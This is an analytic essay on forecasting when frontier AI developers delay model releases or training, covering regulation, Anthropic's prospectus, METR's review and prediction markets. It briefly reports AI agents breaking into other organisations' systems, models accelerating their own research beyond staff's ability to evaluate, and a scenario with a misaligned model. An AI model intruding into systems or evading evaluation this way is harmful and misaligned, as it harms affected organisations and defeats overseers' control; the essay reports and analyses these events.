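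Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't require companies to delay releases. Amodei welcomes it because it supports steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. The accord can't have caused Anthropic and OpenAI to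 promise to admit evaluators, because they had done so more than two weeks earlier.

### Laws that can hold up a model

Few of the legal duties on frontier developers can stop a launch.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Used against Anthropic in June; legal basis disputed | Yes, and can force a model already on sale offline |
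| US executive order of June | Voluntary | By up to 30 days, if the developer takes part |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No; it covers internal controls and audits |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes; the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not directly; developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
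| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not directly; it requires published safety plans and incident reports |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need a permit before launch. The Commission's power to restrict a model is therefore mainly a deterrent. A developer that expects regulatory trouble can also launch elsewhere first, so that only European customers have to wait.

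SB 53 can delay a model's release indirectly, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. If the framework requires a safeguard before release, the company is legally required to finish that safeguard first. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic could lose about $130 million in profit for each week of delay, so the fine alone would not persuade it to wait, though the damage to its reputation might.

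### Amodei's proposed speed limit

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law, three of which would directly affect timing. One would combine independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and another would require developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The third would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to build the next one, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait.

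During the wait, a developer could sell a new model to customers but not use it for research. A company that trained three such models a year would have to do its research without its newest one for 180 to 270 days. Its progress would be delayed by much less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days.

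A legally required wait would hurt each company less than a voluntary one because its American rivals would have to wait too. It would also give companies a reason to present a large advance as several small ones, or to label more of their research as safety work if the law exempted such work, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does. The effect of the wait would depend heavily on who decided what counted as significantly stronger.

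#### The power of the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

The events of June support his concern, since officials took a product from hundreds of millions of people without giving a specific reason. June also showed that the government can do this without a new law. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to follow a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A law could require published criteria, evidence and a right of appeal. Whether Amodei's version would reduce officials' discretion depends on details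 missing from his outline, such as when the agency could extend the wait.

#### Protection for incumbents

Le Pogam also argues that leading companies will write the rules and use them to keep competitors out, because they can afford large legal teams. The rules would apply only to frontier developers, so a small startup that builds products on existing models would escape most of them. The objection is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost of audits and testing just as it began to compete with rivals that already had teams to handle them.

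A waiting period is less useful to incumbents than an expensive audit, because the wait holds back whichever company has the strongest new model and gives the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. A company that wanted only to shield itself from regulation would more likely ask Congress to override state laws.

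#### China

The administration's main argument against slowing down is that China would not wait. If three 90-day waits a year each delayed American developers by the full 90 days, they would lose about nine months a year, more than their average lead of about seven months. The real loss would be smaller for the reason already given, but it would recur every year and could eventually add up to more than the lead.

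According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips and chip security. His reply is a stronger case for one or two delays than for a permanent rule, unless the chip controls keep widening the lead. The administration's own conduct also weakens its argument. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that critics of the June order said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

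Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

### Liability

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. Such a rule can make waiting to release a model much more valuable if the required standard of care is clear.

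In the invented example that introduced the rule for waiting, a week of testing cost the developer $200 million and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%, a reduction worth $50 million to the developer. Suppose the developer's $10 billion share of the loss consists entirely of damages, which a court would award only if the developer had skipped the testing. Doing the testing would then remove the whole 2% chance of paying damages. That is worth $200 million, just enough to cover the cost.

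Once a developer has met the standard of care, another week of testing does not reduce the damages it could owe, however much risk remains. If obeying an AI law were a complete defence, developers would reach that point by doing the legal minimum. This is a good reason to keep liability separate from regulation, as Amodei proposes.

Mowshowitz agrees with him that liability is necessary but not sufficient, because a company's incentives would still differ from society's. No developer gave fear of a lawsuit as its main reason for any of the delays from 2019 to 2026 described so far.

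### What staff and the public have changed

A company needs its researchers, so they can punish a hasty release by leaving, refusing to join or talking to the press. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter about pacing AI progress. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that almost all the signatories wanted better chatbots, medicine and science but not superintelligence in 2027. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. Another commenter had no idea how to measure the speed limit. Without a measure, it is hard to tell whether a company has done what its staff asked.

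OpenAI and Amodei both began talking about pacing over the next two months. The letter may have influenced them, but the Hugging Face break-in gave them a more obvious reason, and OpenAI cited it when it paused training in August. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety shortly before Amodei's September essay, and Alberto thinks the resignation made the public more receptive to its argument. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Coxon changed Anthropic's plans. The company had begun moving engineers to security in April and had paused some training before he left.

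After insiders complained about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Similar complaints about o3 a year later suggest that staff pressure can lead to a public commitment without changing later schedules.

Recruitment may have a steadier effect, because a company doesn't have to admit a mistake to compete for staff. The main evidence is Amodei's account of rivals copying practices that attract recruits. He names no rival and no release that changed as a result, so the claim can't yet be checked against launch dates.

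Protesters have had even less visible effect on timing. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither company is known to have delayed a model in response. Customers often want looser safeguards. Many Fable users complained that its safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic kept the wide safety margin despite the complaints, then widened it again to satisfy the government.

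## What the developer does not disclose

A developer publishes little of what its leaders consider when they set a launch date, which limits how officials, staff and protesters can respond. Outsiders rarely learn the original schedule, the abilities of unreleased models, the results of failed tests, the objections of staff or the business case for release.

### How missing information misleads a forecast

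If a company keeps its original schedule secret, it could describe an ordinary delay as a safety delay, or measure a safety delay from an ambitious date that it would have missed anyway. Forecasters who believed the company's account would overestimate its willingness to wait and predict its next launch too late. If the company delays for safety without announcing it, forecasters would predict the next launch too early, because the company is more patient than its public record suggests.

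Secrecy about unreleased models also tends to make forecasters predict release dates that are too late, because someone who sees only the models on sale will think the developer has further to go than it does. But an unreleased model may also be more dangerous than anything on sale, which would make the developer more likely to restrict access to it. The same forecaster may therefore predict too late a date for limited access and too early a date for general release.

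Failed tests delay a launch beyond the date outsiders expect. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results only when the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the model.

A developer may not disclose that its safety staff object to a launch. If the staff persuade their leaders to wait, the model will launch later than outsiders predicted. If the leaders overrule them, the date stays the same, but outsiders will think the model is safer than its own testers do.

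When a developer doesn't disclose its business case for a release, outsiders usually underestimate the cost of waiting (K) and forecast a date that is too late. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A private promise to either of them could affect a launch date more than anything the company has published.

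### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a prospectus describing its business and its risks. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic had more reason to be exact there than in an essay. It also had reason to list every risk it could think of, since investors can sue over an omission. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common. The prospectus's warnings about what might happen are therefore weak evidence of what the company expects, though its statements about what it has already done are much stronger evidence.

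Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. The public could not read the prospectus until 26 October, less than four weeks before the shares began trading.

In the risk section, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote in an essay five weeks later that the delay was at least six weeks. Anyone who read the risk section in October could have pushed back their forecast for the next Claude model's release before the pretraining run was due to begin.

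Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership on safety. Both descriptions can be true, but the stated reasons differ slightly. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei's essay adds better alignment as a second purpose. The reason given to investors is partly commercial, because a thief who took the weights would also take part of Anthropic's lead.

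#### Competition and automated research

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft in which Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". New models increase customers' use of Claude, and therefore revenue. In November, Amodei said publicly that developers needed to slow down enough to be safe. A company can keep releasing models while slowing development for a while if it launches finished models and postpones the next training run, as Anthropic largely did in November. Its hold on general release is harder to reconcile with continuous launches.

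Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't pace itself unilaterally, except by admitting outside evaluators. This second conclusion was too strong, because Anthropic had disclosed in the same filing a delay that did not depend on its rivals. A specific disclosure like this is more useful to a forecaster than the company's general statements about pacing.

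In his essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he distinguishes AI that helps people with development from AI that builds its successor without them. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic promised in an amended filing to keep people involved even if full automation became possible. The two positions are therefore compatible, but Anthropic emphasised to investors that faster research would keep it competitive, while Amodei emphasised to the public that research had to be slowed.

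Anthropic also warned investors about its dependence on AI more bluntly than it had warned the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that their misbehaviour could undermine that work. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company thought AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had more mildly described self-improvement as not inevitable, but possibly coming sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

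Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic admitted in the amended filing that it had already used AI to develop models whose jump in capability its specialists did not recognise until development was complete. If the company can be late to notice such jumps, outsiders will learn of some of them late even if it keeps nothing secret.

#### Safety spending, and who decides

Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research and called the returns on that spending unclear, according to Wang and Soni. In September, it had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one sample week in July. Many or all of the staff transfers that Amodei described in November came after that week, so the share may have risen since.

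David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would look like a normal business. Anthropic argues that making AI safer requires more powerful models, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The company also told investors that the market would reward trustworthy systems. If so, the value of a week's safety work (Q) is higher than it looks, but any company selling shares has reason to say this.

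The filing is more useful on who decides when to release a model. Mowshowitz explains that one special share gives the founders together 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't force a faster release by voting. They might still influence the founders by selling their shares. A forecaster should give more weight to how the founders have behaved than to what new shareholders want.

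### Testimony, resignations and leaks

OpenAI's history shows how slowly internal disputes become public. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example at the time. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Six months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal.

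Toner was present and gave her account under her own name, but Taylor's reply limits what we can conclude from it. Together, their statements suggest that OpenAI's directors knew little about a launch, but not that the directors would have delayed it had they known more.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His account is strongest on computing power, because he knew firsthand what his team had received, and weaker on why leaders had put products first.

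Sworn evidence came later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to other directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also acknowledged that much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023, because he wrote it before the lawsuit. He had a reason to be truthful under oath about writing it, but the information he got from Murati was still second-hand.

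Anonymous reports are the easiest to doubt, but they often appear early enough to affect a forecast. Unnamed insiders revealed within months of GPT-4o's release that its testing had been compressed. A report is much more credible when the company disputes its conclusion more than its facts, as OpenAI did in that case. Unhappy insiders are more likely to talk to reporters, so leaks probably make a company look more careless than a full record would.

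Outsiders can sometimes find an undisclosed change without a leak. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its AI Safety Level 4, a stricter set of safeguards, by the time its models reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared versions of the policy and found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 in May 2025 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for Level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had discussed the change in a document linked from its website but had not highlighted it in the main list of revisions. A forecaster who relied on the original promise would have wrongly predicted a delay.

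### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei offered outside evaluators a desk at Anthropic, a badge, a company laptop and the same permissions as its own risk teams. The evaluators could talk to staff directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff sit beside the bank's own.

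Evaluators with this access could fill several of the gaps. They could compare the July launch plan with the October one, see test results before the company chose which to publish, and hear objections from people who did not want to resign. They would see the business case only if executives shared it. Infobae also points out that letting others check a company's work does not slow the work down.

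### METR's review of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the review began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. The review is still the best evidence so far of what deep access can reveal.

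Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate was about two times the older rate, though METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3. Across that range, six weeks of progress in late 2026 would equal about eight to 18 weeks at the earlier rate.

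METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that number very uncertain. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

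The unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic's estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, had been 1.7. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Scores from the internal models rule that out. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even well-informed outsiders had guessed too low.

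According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also learned when three of these models finished training: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The July model was still unreleased in early November, more than three months later. A test of how competition affects release times would need these dates, but METR identifies the models only by codenames, so outsiders cannot yet match them to products.

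#### What the review leaves uncertain

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

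The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind several times during the review.

The public still learned more from METR's work with deep access than from its earlier work. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's own report on those risks. It had no objection to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, though it recommended larger and better staff surveys. A reviewer assessing a company's own report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence but is less likely to notice what the company left out.

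METR depends on developers' cooperation. In its *Featured Research*, it acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. METR published its findings two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. This timing does not prove METR's independence, because investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast. The review did not test whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that damaged its business.

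Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra of METR also read the evidence differently on whether the company has crossed its safety framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as thinking, based on her colleagues' report, that it already had. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it might reach the threshold very soon but had not judged any existing model to be past it. Because Anthropic applies the rule, its own reading is the better guide for forecasting whether the framework will slow it down.

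### Checking a claimed delay

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. An outsider can use five questions to judge how closely a claimed delay meets that standard.

| Question | Why it matters | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Was the first date known beforehand? | The company could otherwise count from whatever date it likes | No, but the prospectus mentioned the delay before the run was due |
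| What continued? | Other work can recover the lost time | Smaller research projects; sales; launches of updated models |
| Who verified it? | The company benefits from looking cautious | No outsider has publicly confirmed the dates |
| What would end it? | Without a standard, the company can stop waiting when it suits | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress in January |
| Did another constraint bind at the same time? | The model might have been late anyway | Possibly chips or training data |

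The prospectus doesn't confirm the November date, and METR can't have watched the delay during its review, which ended on 29 October.

Anthropic's security work supports its stated reason for the delay. In August, Anthropic described prototypes of isolated computing systems that it had built to learn how much they would reduce productivity. The company was working on the problem well before it told anyone about the delay. But it would have done some of this work even if it had not postponed the run.

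Anthropic may have had practical reasons to postpone pretraining its next model. It expected to receive the full computing capacity from its contracts with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A run that started in January could use chips that might not have been available in November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also revising its pretraining data to improve alignment, and unfinished data can delay a run whatever the reason for the revision. Neither fact shows that the company was waiting for chips or data, and it might have meant to use the new capacity for customers.

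An outsider can allow for this doubt by lowering their estimate of the delay due to safety. If there was a one-in-three chance that the run would have started three weeks late anyway, the expected delay due to safety is five weeks instead of six.

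## Turning the evidence into a forecast

An outsider can still estimate the probability of a release or a delay, even though developers withhold so much information. The question has to specify the developer, the release stage, the length of delay that counts, the deadline and whose account will decide the outcome, so that people can later agree on whether the forecast came true.

### Questions that can be settled

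Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, has a contract that pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses development or training on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before 2027. A pause of any length counts. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a trader who complained in January 2026 that the question was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development over safety. The full terms list the four companies and The New York Times as sources, but the summary shown to traders names only the newspaper. If a company announced a pause and the newspaper didn't report it, traders could reasonably disagree about the result.

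Metaculus, a forecasting site where people don't bet money, set a much stricter test than Kalshi. Its question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) counted only a pause of every training run above a certain size. Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments in the summer of 2026 fits Kalshi's wording but would not have met that test.

A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, comes closer to a good wording. The company must give safety as its primary reason and take a concrete step, such as halting the training of a specific model or delaying a product. A promise to prioritise safety doesn't count. A more complete version might be "Will OpenAI announce by 31 March 2027 that it has postponed the general release of [named model] by at least 14 days, primarily for safety?"

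A forecast also needs to define "release" carefully. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable, a version with more safeguards, to the public on 9 June. A forecast of a release by the end of April would have been correct only if limited access counted. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* excluded closed betas and private access, so the April launch did not count.

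Those rules still left room for dispute. Shortly after Fable came out, Polymarket added a clause that counted any model Anthropic described as "Mythos-class". Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that people who had bet on other dates objected that Fable was far more limited than the model in the original leak. Total trading in the market had reached nearly $3 million. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) avoided the problem by naming Fable, and it also accepted access through a developer interface or a major cloud catalogue.

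The name a forecasting question uses for a model can change the odds. In mid-August, traders gave "Astra" a 40% chance of general release by 15 September, while Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* showed a 21% chance for "GPT-6". OpenAI then launched a single model called GPT-6 Astra. Traders may have doubted that OpenAI would call the model GPT-6, but they had traded only about $10 on that question in the previous day, so its price may have been uninformative.

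### A rate from past delays

A base rate is the simplest starting point. If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a given time is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

where exp(−rate × time) is the chance that none happens. Suppose the question is whether any frontier developer will disclose a new safety delay in December 2026 or January 2027, not counting extensions of old ones.

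The table of 2026 delays lists ten measures, but the public learned of them on only seven occasions: once in April, twice in August, three times in September and once in November. (This counts Anthropic's prospectus and its November essay as one occasion.) Seven occasions in 11 months is a rate of 0.64 a month, which gives a 72% chance of at least one occasion in a two-month period. Counting all ten measures separately would raise the chance to 84%, but would treat the three parts of Anthropic's November announcement as unrelated.

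The result depends heavily on which months the forecaster counts.

| Period | Occasions | Rate per month | Chance of at least one in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1 | 0.08 | 15% |
| January to July 2026 | 1 | 0.14 | 25% |
| August and September 2026 | 5 | 2.5 | 99% |
| October and November 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 63% |
| January to November 2026 | 7 | 0.64 | 72% |

If occasions arose at a constant rate of 0.64 a month, five or more would fall in August and September only about 1% of the time. The probability that some two-month stretch of the year would have that many is higher, but the clustering is still hard to attribute to luck.

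When one developer discloses an incident, others tend to disclose theirs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in on 5 August, and Google disclosed three on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Each disclosure gives a developer a reason to tighten its rules, so the delays that follow are not independent.

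A forecaster can handle this by treating calm and busy periods separately. If there is a 30% chance of another incident like the one in July, followed by another cluster of delays, and a 70% chance that the rate stays where it was from January to July, the chance of a new delay is 47% (0.3 × 99% plus 0.7 × 25%). With a 50% chance of an incident, it rises to 62%. The chance of an incident is a judgement, and the calculation slightly overstates the chance of a delay because an incident in late January would leave little time for delays to follow. The result is still a better forecast than 72%, which assumes that December will resemble an average of two very different periods.

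These are also rates of disclosure. Developers probably delay models more often than the public hears.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. Prices for a series of deadlines also show when traders think the event is most likely. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) had these prices on 14 August, a week after OpenAI announced that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

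| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline | The same, if not yet released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% | 63% |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% | 50% |

The last column is a hazard rate for each period. Traders thought OpenAI would most likely launch in the second half of September, but it began the rollout on 3 September. They got the month right but somewhat overestimated how long the safety work would take.

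Traders made the opposite mistake when the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. On 14 June, Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) gave a 55% chance that the model would be back by 22 June and a 77% chance that it would be back by 1 July. It came back on 1 July.

Traders did best when they had a leak. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the market's odds of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5 by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week after one of the company's tools revealed signs of the model. OpenAI released it on 23 April. Some traders look for such signs systematically. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) describes a Harvard student who searches the source files of Google's apps for changes that suggest a new Gemini model is coming. Prices based on such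 clues are useful in the last days before a launch, but they help little in forecasting a decision that executives have not yet made.

Pauses have been harder to forecast. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed Kalshi's contract implying a 13% chance of a pause in early June. Two months later OpenAI paused some of its training, which appears to meet the contract's broad wording. One pause doesn't prove that 13% was wrong, since events with that probability should happen about one time in eight.

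On 10 October, after several more pauses, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining. Delaying a run that has not begun is arguably not a pause, so two careful people who knew the facts could score the forecast differently.

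Few people bet on pauses, which makes the prices less reliable. When little money is at stake, a mistaken price can last because traders earn almost nothing by correcting it. By February, Kalshi's pause contract had drawn about $27,000 in 14 months. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that Kalshi's market on which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026 had drawn $8.7 million by mid-August. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's share listing had drawn $6 million by late October.

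We would need hundreds of results, rather than a handful, to tell whether these markets are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Future Is an Asset* cites research in which prediction markets inside companies such as Google and Ford cut forecasting errors by up to 25% compared with experts. Those markets drew on what the companies' employees knew, but Kalshi bars the developers' employees, and anyone else with important non-public information, from trading its pause contract.

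### When insiders trade

Some insiders trade anyway. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The analytics firm Unusual Whales had identified 77 suspicious positions linked to events at OpenAI, spread across 60 accounts. In the hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts placed more than $309,000 in bets. Such timing doesn't prove insider trading, because someone who had found an early clue in public files might bet the same way.

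US prosecutors have also charged a Google security engineer with using the company's unpublished data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. His alleged bets were on search rankings, not model releases, according to 蕃新聞's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information. Suppose a contract on an October launch costs 60 cents, and an employee knows the model has failed its tests. The employee bets against the launch at 40 cents and collects a dollar when the model doesn't launch. The 60 cents of profit comes from a trader who had no way of knowing about the failed tests. But the employee's bet also pushes the contract's price down, which gives everyone who merely reads the price a more accurate forecast.

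The benefit may not last. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, they will bet less, and the price will be less accurate whenever no insider is trading. The information can also come too late to help, as with the bets placed hours before the browser launch.

Insiders might also influence the outcome. In November 2026, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered Kalshi to halt markets on which words President Trump would say. It had earlier warned of manipulation in markets whose result depends on one person's conduct, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. A release date depends on a few executives, so the same risk applies. A manager who had bet on a delay would have a reason to argue for one.

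### Panels and scenarios

Groups of forecasters can give probabilities for events that too few people would bet on. On the Metaculus question about whether all large training runs would be paused before 2026, the median forecast was 4% in January 2025, 2.5% in June and 0.1% in October. No such pause is known to have happened in that period. Forecasters also gave a 10% chance that three or more developers would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026, and Metaculus resolved that question as No.

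This record is good, but it was easy to achieve. Someone who answered "no pause" to every question without reading it would have scored just as well until August 2026, and then been wrong several times in two months. Low forecasts from years with few or no pauses are therefore weak evidence that a panel would notice when pauses were becoming more likely.

Experts may forecast better if they have to work through how an event would come about. In a two-day workshop, Metaculus had professional forecasters and subject experts combine forecasts with scenario planning to assess policies for reducing AI risk. Scenarios, which are detailed stories about the future, help people notice causes they would otherwise miss, but a vivid story can also seem more likely than it is.

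*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario about AI development. In it, a fictional American company withholds a powerful model from the public in January 2027, citing the danger but mainly wanting to use the model for its own research. Later, a leak reveals evidence that a newer model is misaligned, when a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. The company races on in one ending and slows down in the other.

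Measured progress in 2025 ran at roughly two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to its authors' own grading. This result doesn't test the scenario's assumptions about withholding models, which concern later years. The delays of 2026 partly support those assumptions. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public while its staff used it, almost a year earlier than the fictional company does in the scenario. But developers began pausing after their agents broke into other companies' systems, whereas the slowdown in *AI 2027* begins with a leak.

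### Will Anthropic begin pretraining by 31 January 2027?

The event to forecast is the start of large-scale pretraining, not counting small test runs, of the base model that Anthropic postponed in November.

Too few developers have announced a date for restarting delayed work to give a useful base rate, so the starting probability has to come from Anthropic's plan. With the minimum six-week delay, even a run due on 30 November would start on 11 January, leaving 20 days to spare, but large projects often slip by more than that. A starting probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, seems reasonable.

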